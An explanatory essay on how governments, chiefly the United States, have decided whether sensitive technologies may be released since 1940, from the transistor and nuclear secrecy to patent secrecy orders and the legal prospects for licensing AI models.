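# How governments decide whether sensitive technology may be released: practice since 1940 and the case for weighing risks to society first

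## What a release decision is and who makes it

A release decision is a choice about whether a technology, or the knowledge needed to build it, may pass beyond the group that controls it. This can happen through publication, a sale, a licence or a service open to the public. Since 1940 governments, the United States government above all, have faced this choice over radar, atomic energy, satellite navigation, codes and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In some cases the state owned the technology outright, but in others a company did, and officials had to hear about it early enough to object. The transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that modern computers contain by the billion, came from a company, and the American armed services had one week to object to its release.

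### The transistor, June 1948

In December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, pressed two gold contacts onto a slab of germanium and found that the device amplified an electrical signal. Until then, amplification had required vacuum tubes, which were bulky and fragile and used a lot of power. When they showed the device to Bell's managers on 23 December, it raised the power of a speech signal at least eighteenfold, according to *True Genius*, a biography of Bardeen (Hoddeson, 2002).

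Bell kept the transistor secret for six months. Staff used the code name "surface states", and the inventors knew that others were close to the same discovery. *Walter Brattain* (Weiner, 1974) records Brattain's memory of a physics meeting early in 1948, where a Purdue University researcher studying the same material wondered aloud what would happen if somebody put a second contact beside the first. Brattain, who had already done this with Bardeen, said that it sounded like a good experiment and walked away.

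On 23 June 1948 Ralph Bown, who directed research at Bell, demonstrated the transistor to a group of officers and told them that the press would see the same demonstration a week later. He deliberately did not ask for permission, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). Brattain explained to Weiner that officers who were asked whether the device should be secret would be afraid to say no. If Bell simply announced its plans, they would have to raise the question themselves, and they might not. Brattain thought that Bell would have tried to fight a secrecy ruling. Some of the officers did want to keep the device secret until they better understood what it could do, PBS reports, but none of the services acted.

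That week, the military sent word that one of its own laboratories had something similar and wanted to join the announcement. Bown hurried to the Washington area with William Shockley, the head of the group in which Bardeen and Brattain worked, and Shockley showed that the laboratory's device was not similar. The press conference went ahead in New York on 30 June. The next day's *New York Times* covered it in a few paragraphs on page 46 (Linda Hall Library, *The Transistor*, 2022).

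These accounts rely on Bell's side of the story, and Brattain was speaking 26 years after the event. It remains unclear what the officers said to one another and why those who favoured secrecy let the matter drop. But the accounts agree on the interval and the outcome. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, which is blunter than the others about the motive, Bell gave the military only a week so that it could not block the release on national security grounds. No official ever decided to release the transistor; the government had a chance to stop the release and did not take it.

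### What was released, and when

Release seldom happens all at once. The June announcement and the July scientific paper disclosed that the transistor existed and roughly how it worked. Bell then gave samples to individuals and institutions; Weiner found a list in Brattain's files of more than 300 transistors distributed by about 1950. In September 1951, some 300 scientists and engineers attended a Bell symposium on military applications. Mervin Kelly, by then Bell's president, told them that faster use of the transistor would serve national security, according to SMECC's *1951 Transistor Symposium*. The attendees learned what the transistor could do but little about how to make one.

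Companies that paid $25,000 for that knowledge could send people to a second symposium in April 1952, which ran for more than a week and included a tour of the transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999) counts 26 licensees, from the United States and abroad, while the Computer History Museum's *1952* has 40 companies attending. The first security restriction in this account applied to the April proceedings, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The Linda Hall Library says they were classified at first and published as a set later.

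The transistor was cleared for release in a week, but the manual for making it was not. Restricting the manual more tightly than the device makes some sense. In the mid-1970s a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that, apart from technologies of direct military value, export controls should target design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished products. The panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, was president of Texas Instruments, which had learned to make transistors from Bell in 1952.

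A release is partial when a government or company limits it by recipient, quality, time or conditions. Bell's fee and invitation list made its release partial, though their purpose was commercial.

### The basic terms

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military uses, or both helpful and harmful ones. The transistor is dual use by either definition. The first consumer product to use it, in 1952, was a hearing aid, and AT&T charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell. In 1958 the US Air Force committed itself to using semiconductors, which include transistors, in its Minuteman nuclear missile. Federal agencies bought 38 per cent of American semiconductor shipments by value in 1955 and 48 per cent in 1960, or $258 million out of $542 million. History of Computer Communications reproduces these figures, which cover all semiconductor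 devices; the government's share of transistors alone was much higher. The same device had both civilian and military uses, so an official in 1948 could not have held back the military ones while releasing the transistor for civilian use.

Classification makes information legally secret. Officials mark it, for example as "Secret", and restrict who may see it. Declassification lifts the restriction. American officials classify most information under presidential orders, but nuclear information has its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and its own category, Restricted Data. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, until officials release it.

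A secrecy order is narrower and forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Shockley had already encountered this kind of secrecy. After news of nuclear fission reached New York in 1939, he and a colleague, James Fisk, worked out how much uranium a reactor would need. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, filed for a patent on their design. Brattain told Weiner that the application went into a secret file and stayed there until after the war.

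Export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. An export in this sense need not cross a border. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that in February 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on computer memory that they needed an export licence before they could admit scientists from the Communist bloc. Such rules later covered events like Bell's 1952 symposium, which foreign firms attended.

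### Technology the state owns, and technology it does not

If officials do nothing, technology that the state owns stays secret, while technology in private hands gets out.

Wartime radar research is an example of the first situation, in which the government owns the technology and decides how much to release. The US government had paid for the research through the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran American military science during the Second World War. When the war ended, the agency had to choose what to publish. It approved disclosure of the microwave radar work done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also produced a broad set of summary reports on wartime research, but placed them under tight restrictions and had only 250 copies printed. Wallerstein judges that the radar publications enormously benefited universities and industry in the United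 States and abroad, including in the Soviet Union. Officials later faced the same kind of choice with the Global Positioning System, the US military's satellite navigation network.

With the transistor, the burden was instead on the government to object, and Bell's managers understood this. They could go ahead if nobody objected within a week, and busy officers with no procedure for the case were unlikely to object. The Atomic Energy Act puts the burden on those who want to release nuclear information, since a private physicist's reactor calculation starts out secret just as a government laboratory's does. Hardly any other field has such a rule.

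It is not always clear who owns a technology. Brattain insisted that no military money had supported the transistor work, and that Bell briefed the services out of a sense of duty and to make classification unlikely. But Washington had greatly increased its funding of semiconductor research during the war, including at Bell, and Bardeen's decisive change to the experiment was to use a special germanium that Purdue researchers had developed during the war. The government could have used this history as the start of a claim on the transistor.

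Private holders of sensitive technology sometimes withhold it without being ordered to. Brattain recalled that, before the government had classified anything, physicists working on fission agreed to stop publishing and circulated their papers among themselves.

### Two kinds of harm

Releasing a technology can cause security harm if a hostile state or terrorist group copies it, learns to defeat it or uses it to build something worse. Release can also harm society without any adversary, because ordinary use of the technology can cause accidents, pollute, put people out of work or make it easier for the authorities to watch them.

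The distinction matters because secrecy affects the two differently. Withholding a technology from a rival may give the owner lead time, the period before the rival rediscovers it, steals it or buys it elsewhere. Withholding it does much less to prevent harm to society if the owner keeps using it, and may make things worse because secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the technology.

Discussions of AI tend to mix security risks with risks to society. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, collects other people's warnings about AI. Some concern lost jobs, biased decisions and disinformation that weakens social cohesion. Others concern a country falling behind its rivals, or AI that helps somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon. The weapon case raises questions of security, even though the victims would be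 the general public, because the harm still depends on a hostile user. An official has to ask who could already build such a weapon and how much release would add to that ability.

The official release process mostly addresses those questions. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history and handbook of the American system, gives three reasons to classify weapons technology: to keep surprise, to stop an adversary from preparing countermeasures, and to stop it from building the same weapon sooner. Quist writes that the information democracies classify falls mainly into five areas, which are military operations, weapons technology, diplomacy, intelligence and codes, and none of these covers a new technology's effects on the people who live with it.

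Trade and patent law followed the same pattern. Under the Export Control Act of 1949, the government had to prevent exports that might add to the economic or military potential of Communist countries. Under the patent secrecy law of 1951, patent applications go to the Defense Department if the inventions may have military uses. Neither law would restrict an invention likely to pollute a river or eliminate an occupation unless it had a military use.

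Other agencies, such as drug regulators, do look for harm to society. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the likely effects of technologies on society. But these bodies have usually dealt with products one sector at a time, and few have taken part in decisions on secrecy or export. Neither Brattain's account of June 1948 nor PBS's mentions anyone asking what the transistor might do to the people who made vacuum tubes.

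### The five steps

A government that took a release decision in full would go through five steps.

1. It gets a say, by learning of the technology and finding a legal power to act before release settles the matter.
2. It estimates what an adversary would gain from release, beyond what that adversary has or will soon have anyway.
3. It weighs the benefits of release, to trade, science, allies and the public, against that security risk.
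4. It estimates the harm that the technology would do to society in ordinary use.
5. It chooses how much to release, from everything to nothing, with many kinds of partial release in between.

Few real decisions contain all five. In 1948 the services were barely given the first, and they discussed the second only among themselves. Governments tend to consider harm to society late, if at all, but there is a case for estimating it first, while a technology is still easy to change.

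### The main episodes, 1940 to 2026

The dates of the early American controls are Wallerstein's, and those for nuclear diplomacy are Vermeer's.

- July 1940: The United States begins to control exports.
- September 1940: A British mission gives the United States the cavity magnetron, the device behind compact radar.
- September 1942: Washington issues classification rules for the whole government.
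- August 1945: The US government publishes the Smyth Report, an official account of how it made the atomic bomb.
- 1946: The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear information under secrecy by default.
- June 1948: Bell Laboratories announces the transistor, and the armed services do not object.
- 1949: The United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate controls on exports to Communist countries.
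- 1951: Congress passes the patent secrecy law.
- 1953: The United States launches Atoms for Peace, which spreads civilian nuclear technology.
- 1958: The United States and the Soviet Union declassify parts of their research on nuclear fusion.
- 1968: Governments open the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for signature.
- 1975: Biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on safeguards for genetic engineering.
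- 1975 to 2000: The US government tries to control civilian cryptography and gives up.
- 1979: The US government wins a court order that stops a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then drops the case.
- 1983 to 2000: The United States opens GPS to civilians in stages.
- 2011 to 2012: A US advisory board asks two research teams to withhold details of modified bird flu viruses, then reverses itself.
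- 2019: OpenAI, an American AI company, releases its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse.
- 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- June 2026: Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, receives a government order that bears on their release.

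## How a government gets a say before release

To stop a release, officials must learn of the technology in time and have the legal power to act. Since 1940 the United States has sought both through the goodwill of scientists, a statute that makes nuclear information secret from the moment it is created, the screening of patent applications, and conditions on public money. Ralph Bown showed such goodwill when he gave the armed services a week's notice of the transistor, which no law required. All four methods can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts presume that a government ban imposed before publication, called a prior restraint, is unlawful.

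### Physicists who censored themselves

Physicists, not generals, began nuclear secrecy. Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first reactor, later gave most of the credit to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré working at Columbia University in New York. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law might restrict dangerous AI, quotes Fermi's remark. Early in 1939, weeks after news of fission reached New York, Szilard asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others and keep a chain reaction going. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in *Nature* that spring, and the Columbia physicists then published theirs. By the end of April, scientists in Germany had written to their government about chain reactions.

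The idea fared better once war had started. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. In a passage of his history of classification that Mark and Scher reprint, Quist judges that the most important withheld paper was probably a different one. It reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone very differently had its scientists seen the American figure. That is possible, but they would also have had to trust that figure over their own.

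In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a formal system for reviewing papers before publication to the National Research Council, through which American scientists advised the government. The council set up a Reference Committee that spring, with subcommittees for different fields, and Breit chaired the one on uranium. According to the Smyth Report of 1945, an editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, who circulated it to the subcommittee and told the editor what the members thought. Authors could still get credit for being first. The *Physical Review* held several papers on plutonium and printed them in 1946 with the dates on which it had received them.

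The committee had no legal authority, but the Smyth Report judged it very successful. Some papers still got through. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The committee could do nothing about work abroad or papers already in print, and the lack of new papers was also a clue that the work was secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched American journals for papers on fission and found none. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

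The scheme worked as well as it did because few people could do the research, most of them knew one another, and nearly all feared a German bomb. Voluntary review of AI models before release depends on the same kind of consent.

### A whole subject secret by law

In 1946, Congress replaced a voluntary system with a compulsory one. The first version of the Atomic Energy Act was fairly liberal towards research, and its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information". Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the arrest of 22 people. Members of Congress feared that spies were stealing atomic secrets on a large scale, and they toughened the bill. The section became "Control of Information", and the Act created an Atomic Energy Commission to enforce it.

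The Act defined Restricted Data, the born-secret category, as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. Congress let private companies into nuclear power in 1954 but did not exempt private work from this category.

The definition extended even to private research on the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235, the kind that fuels reactors and bombs. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed a simple and efficient machine while a captive in the Soviet Union, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. A centrifuge plant would be smaller and easier to hide than the factories the United States then used. The Commission made further work secret, and West Germany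 and the Netherlands did the same at its request.

Several American companies wanted to develop centrifuges with their own money. The Commission held that anything they discovered would be Restricted Data, even if they had used no government funds or information. It let some of them continue under its security rules until 1967, when it told them to stop because it feared that private work would help the technology spread to countries that wanted weapons, though it continued its own programme. The claim that a company's own discovery could be a state secret rested on the Commission's reading of the Act, and no court ruled on it.

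The Act's weakness is that it does not alert the government to the information. An outsider who works out something secret may not know that it is secret, and officials may hear of it only by luck or because someone chooses to tell them. In 1950 the Commission learned that *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had led theoretical work on the wartime bomb. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Punishing a leak is also awkward, because a public trial can confirm or spread the secret. Mark and Scher find that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare. Even when prosecutors accused Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 of having passed nuclear documents to Israel, they charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

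### Patent screening

Patent applications give governments early notice of inventions. An applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and normally does so before the public sees anything. Congress used this notice to impose secrecy in both world wars, and made the power permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to Nestor's law review article on the Act, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), Congress acted then because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime powers, and the inventions still under wartime orders would have become public.

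The review starts when an inventor files a patent application. Filing abroad first does not avoid it, because an invention made in the United States needs a licence for foreign filing, and a domestic application counts as the request for one. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. The last version that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released the 2009 list with everything but the broad headings blacked out. Britain, which also screens patents for security, released its own 2008 list with few deletions, and Nestor reasonably doubts that the American list needed so many.

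According to *Patent Security Reviews*, a page from the Defense Department's technology security agency (DTSA), the patent office refers any application that matches the list to the Defense Department, the Department of Energy or another agency designated by the President. The agency that receives the application gives an opinion on whether disclosure would harm national security. If it concludes that disclosure would, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. Nobody in this process has to consider the invention's potential value to industry or medicine.

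USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), an official notice, describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest prevents unlawful export while permitting the widest use of the information that export rules allow, including patent filings in certain friendly countries. The second applies to material that is already classified and requires the inventor to handle it as such. The third, a general order, covers all other cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department. Under any of these orders, the office can examine the application but cannot grant a patent. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention risks losing the patent, a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

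An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it yearly for as long as it says the national interest requires. An order in force during a war continues until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends, according to FindLaw's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, which reproduces the statute. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that did not lapse until the late 1970s, so the yearly review that Congress wrote into the Act did not operate for almost three decades. One application for a cipher device, filed in 1936, became a patent in 2000.

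An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift or loosen the order, but the office forwards the request to the defence agency, which decides. If the request is refused, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Under section 183 of the U.S. Code's patent title, the inventor can also apply for compensation to the agency that asked for the order, from the time the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent until six years after the patent issues. If the two sides cannot agree on a figure, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who makes no claim to the agency has to wait for the patent before going to court.

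In practice, compensation is hard to get. The inventor must prove what the invention would have earned, without having been able to sell it or show it to a customer. A 1980 House of Representatives report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

The number of secrecy orders in force has been growing. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported 5,680 at the end of fiscal year 2016. The table gives the Patent Office's later figures, as published in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

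| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy asked for 168 of the 356 new orders in 2024 and the Air Force for 113. Over the five years, 76 of the 674 new orders, about one in nine, were on private inventors. The Patent Office's figures do not show how many of the orders in force bind private inventors. In *Your patent sucks*, a video for inventors, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) gives fiscal 2025 figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. Hansen cites no source, but the total fits the trend.

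Patent screening has large gaps because it misses anything that a company keeps as a trade secret or an inventor publishes before filing. The director of the National Security Agency acknowledged the second gap in 1979, a year after secrecy orders on civilian cryptographers caused an outcry. If the inventor in question had published in an academic journal, the director said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." American law lets inventors file up to a year after publishing, and Nestor argues that a reform in force since 2013 made it safer to disclose before filing, particularly abroad. Nestor offers no evidence that inventors now do so more often, and concedes that many have good reason not to, because early disclosure can prevent them from getting patents in China and much of Europe.

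### Conditions on public money

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for, so officials usually knew of the work already. Funding also lets them set conditions on release, because the recipient accepts the terms before starting. In a classified contract, the agency specifies which parts of the work are secret. A standard Defense Department clause also forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a project without approval, except for fundamental research and information that is already public.

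Universities have more freedom. Under a directive that President Reagan issued in September 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control them for security reasons should classify the work. Officials therefore have to recognise a dangerous result before anyone has obtained it. In the bird flu case of 2011, the US government had paid for the experiments, but its advisory board considered secrecy only after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment.

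Work on private money escapes such conditions, which is why Brattain's point about the transistor's funding mattered.

### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

Only one court has directly ruled on the born-secret rule, in a case over an article in *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. They hoped that demystifying the weapons would improve public debate and the chances of disarmament. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, Morland visited weapons plants and interviewed employees with the permission of the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Morland had no security clearance or access to classified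 documents, though some interviewees may have let secrets slip.

Morland pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from this. A fission bomb sits at one end of a hollow container and the fusion fuel at the other, and radiation from the first explosion compresses the fuel until it ignites.

The department learned of the article informally. Day had sent drafts to reviewers, and a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave one to George Rathjens, a professor there who had for years challenged students to design a workable hydrogen bomb. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish it and, when the editors dismissed the suggestion, sent the draft to the department. The editors submitted the final version themselves in March 1979. Officials told them it contained Restricted Data, the editors said they would print it anyway, and the government went to federal court.

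Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of the article on 9 March, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He said at the hearing that he would have to think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. Later that month he issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. He heard no live witnesses and declined a proposal to have a panel of experts examine the article. Both sides filed sworn statements, some of them secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read the secret ones but could not discuss them with their clients. Bethe supported the government. Theodore Postol, of the government's Argonne laboratory, replied that any competent physicist could derive the article's content from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the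 Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's case.

Warren feared that the article would help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think a reader could use it to build one in a basement. The government similarly claimed that publication would make it more likely that other countries got the weapon, or got it sooner.

Warren found three differences between his case and the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Pentagon Papers concerned past events, the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorised a ban, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one in his case. He also did not see why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

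Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. A wrongful ban would infringe the freedom of the press, and he acknowledged that, to the court's knowledge, no American judge had ever restrained a publication in this way. Wrongly refusing a ban might lead to nuclear war, in which case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot", as *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, quotes the opinion. But this argument can justify almost any ban if the imagined disaster is large enough. In making it, he also gave little attention to how much the article added to what a determined government could find out for itself.

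A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that the mistake did not make them public. The ruling was classified, so the defendants could not read it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case. Meanwhile, a group of scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could have done from open sources. The department classified their letter, but newspapers printed it.

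In August Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator with a design worked out from public sources. The department obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September. The government then gave up its case. Courts do not decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties, and once the information was in print there was nothing left to restrain. The Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October without ruling on whether Warren had been right or whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

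Morland's article appeared in November 1979, after a delay of more than six months. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### What courts would probably accept today

Warren's injunction binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never considered the born-secret rule. The Court generally lets the government stop a publication in advance only in extreme cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it gave the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as an example. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. That standard requires more certainty of harm than Warren did when he weighed two possible errors.

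The Invention Secrecy Act might be open to challenge on these grounds when it is applied to private inventors, but no court has ruled on whether it violates the First Amendment. Nestor found only two relevant cases in which an inventor raised the First Amendment. In one, the Air Force had a secrecy order placed on the Damnjanovic family's invention, a defence for aircraft against heat-seeking missiles. The family sued after the order ended, and the court held in 2015 that they had no standing because the injury to their speech was over. An inventor who sues while the order is in force has to argue about a secret, and the government can ask the court to dismiss a case that would expose one. The Act has survived for more than seventy years, but that is weaker support for its constitutionality than a ruling in its favour would be.

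Mark and Scher apply the same doctrine to AI, and distinguish a secrecy rule from a licensing rule. Classifying AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research would be a classic prior restraint, an outright ban on publishing, and would have to meet Stewart's test. They think that would take hard evidence of the danger, because no clear precedent lets the government ban publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one. By contrast, the judges in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do.

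A licence requirement for releasing AI models would stand a better chance in court. Courts have allowed officials to require permission in advance if the scheme has clear standards and quick decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, as instructions to a machine rather than as speech. Training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, would have more protection. They draw on the Bernstein litigation of the 1990s over encryption software, which never reached the Supreme Court.

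A judge would review a licensing rule more strictly if it targeted the content of a model's output. A rule that applies regardless of content has to serve an important public interest. A rule against instructions for biological weapons, for example, targets content, so the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The government rarely meets that standard, but Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

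Both authors work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and they call licensing and research secrecy sound policies, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. The safeguards they rely on come from cases about film censors, parade permits and licences for sex shops. A judge might not readily extend them to a product that hundreds of millions of people use to write and read.

Mark and Scher also conclude that no existing agency has the power to license or classify AI models in general, and that a court would be unlikely to find that power in an older statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied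 on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure supplies for defence. Nobody challenged the order in court before his successor revoked it, but Mark and Scher consider that law a poor basis for restricting a release. It was written to ensure that the government can obtain what it needs, whereas a release ban restricts other people's access.

Even under a new statute, an agency could still take months to issue a major rule. Before proposing the rule, the agency normally submits it to the White House for a review that can take up to 90 days. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and a final review can take another 90 days. Congress could waive most of these steps, and existing exemptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies might cover some AI rules.

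## Estimating what release gives an adversary

Officials who can stop a release then have to estimate what a hostile state could do with the technology that it could not soon do without the release. Almost every technical fact is useful to somebody, so usefulness alone is a poor test. The deciding factor is how much lead time the owner still has, because release gives it away. American officials wrote a rule for this in 1945, when they had to decide how much to tell the public about the atomic bomb.

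### The rule of 15 scientists

Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first release of atomic information, since it showed the world that a uranium bomb works. The bombing of Nagasaki showed that a plutonium bomb works too. The Smyth Report followed within days, on 11 August according to Quist and on 12 August according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Energy Department history.

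General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth to write the report, and wanted rules for what it could contain. Smyth drew them up with Richard Tolman, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who advised Groves. They sorted their tests into three groups:

1. **Value.** The fact is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
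2. **Existing knowledge.** Competent scientists generally know the fact already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they know and from the project's success.
3. **Difficulty.** The fact has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The group would have 15 members, of whom no more than five would be senior.

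Quist understands the rules to mean that a fact had to pass at least one test in every group. But the wording he prints has an "or" between the second and third groups, which would allow the release of a valuable fact that met either one. On that looser reading, Smyth could print something that bore directly on bomb production if a competent physicist could guess it. Either way, he had to leave out how to construct the bomb.

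The college laboratory test amounts to a threshold of 15 scientist-years. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a handbook chapter on classification, describes it as the only known numerical guidance of its kind and still suitable for Energy Department decisions. The chapter limits the test to cases where the scientific principles are already known and only straightforward work remains, such as measuring how readily an element captures neutrons.

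Without that condition, the test can badly underestimate how much a fact would help an adversary. Fifteen scientists might find an answer within a year if told which question to work on, but take far longer otherwise. A warhead designed to destroy hardened structures cost the United States about $10 million to develop. The chapter cites an estimate that an adversary that knew which technical approach had succeeded could have developed one for about $2 million.

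### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet bomb programme is evidence of how well the rules worked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several historians, quotes Michael Gordin's finding that Soviet planners used the Smyth Report as a guide to methods of separating uranium isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. The report was also a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers the state drafted into the project. It revealed the scale of the American effort, and its omissions hinted at which methods probably did not work.

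Groves guarded the most advanced technical details, but his critics in the government thought that the general outline would save the Soviets time. Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" in the late 1940s. Smyth and Tolman had tested facts one at a time, which does not measure what a reader gains from having all of them in order.

Officials still had reasons to publish. They thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb and that the Soviets could easily get most of the material anyway. An official account would also show reporters and tens of thousands of former project employees what they could disclose, whereas without one, information would have leaked haphazardly.

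Neither Groves nor the critics knew how much Soviet spies had already taken. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Having two sources reassured the scientists that American intelligence had not planted the design. The essay concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying, but adds that the time saved may have mattered strategically.

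Most of the work in the Manhattan Project went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium rather than designing bombs, so the Western allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. With their poorer ore, the Soviets would have struggled to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest kind of bomb, but they could make plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze the metal inwards. The spies had supplied that design, and the stolen papers mattered so much because they offered a way around the shortage of material.

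Skill was a further obstacle. Frank Spedding, a chemist who had worked on the project, wrote in 1949 that the real secret of the bomb lay in "extensive scientific and industrial know-how" and the ability to work on a large scale. Part of this skill is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words. Spies can copy a drawing far more easily than an experienced engineer's judgement. The historians' evidence supports Spedding on the importance of skill and materials, though Stalin evidently valued the documents too. He chose to imitate the American route because he thought it the fastest and most reliable.

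### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report left most of the project's results secret, and scientists and contractors pressed the Army to release more. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed Tolman to lead a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They met in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November and sent Groves their first report three days later.

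The committee listed eight reasons to release information:

1. It would advance general science.
2. It would advance the non-military side of nuclear science.
3. It would advance the military side of nuclear science.
4. It would advance general technology.
5. It would advance non-military nuclear technology.
6. It would advance military nuclear technology.
7. People outside the project already substantially knew it.
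8. Others could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments.

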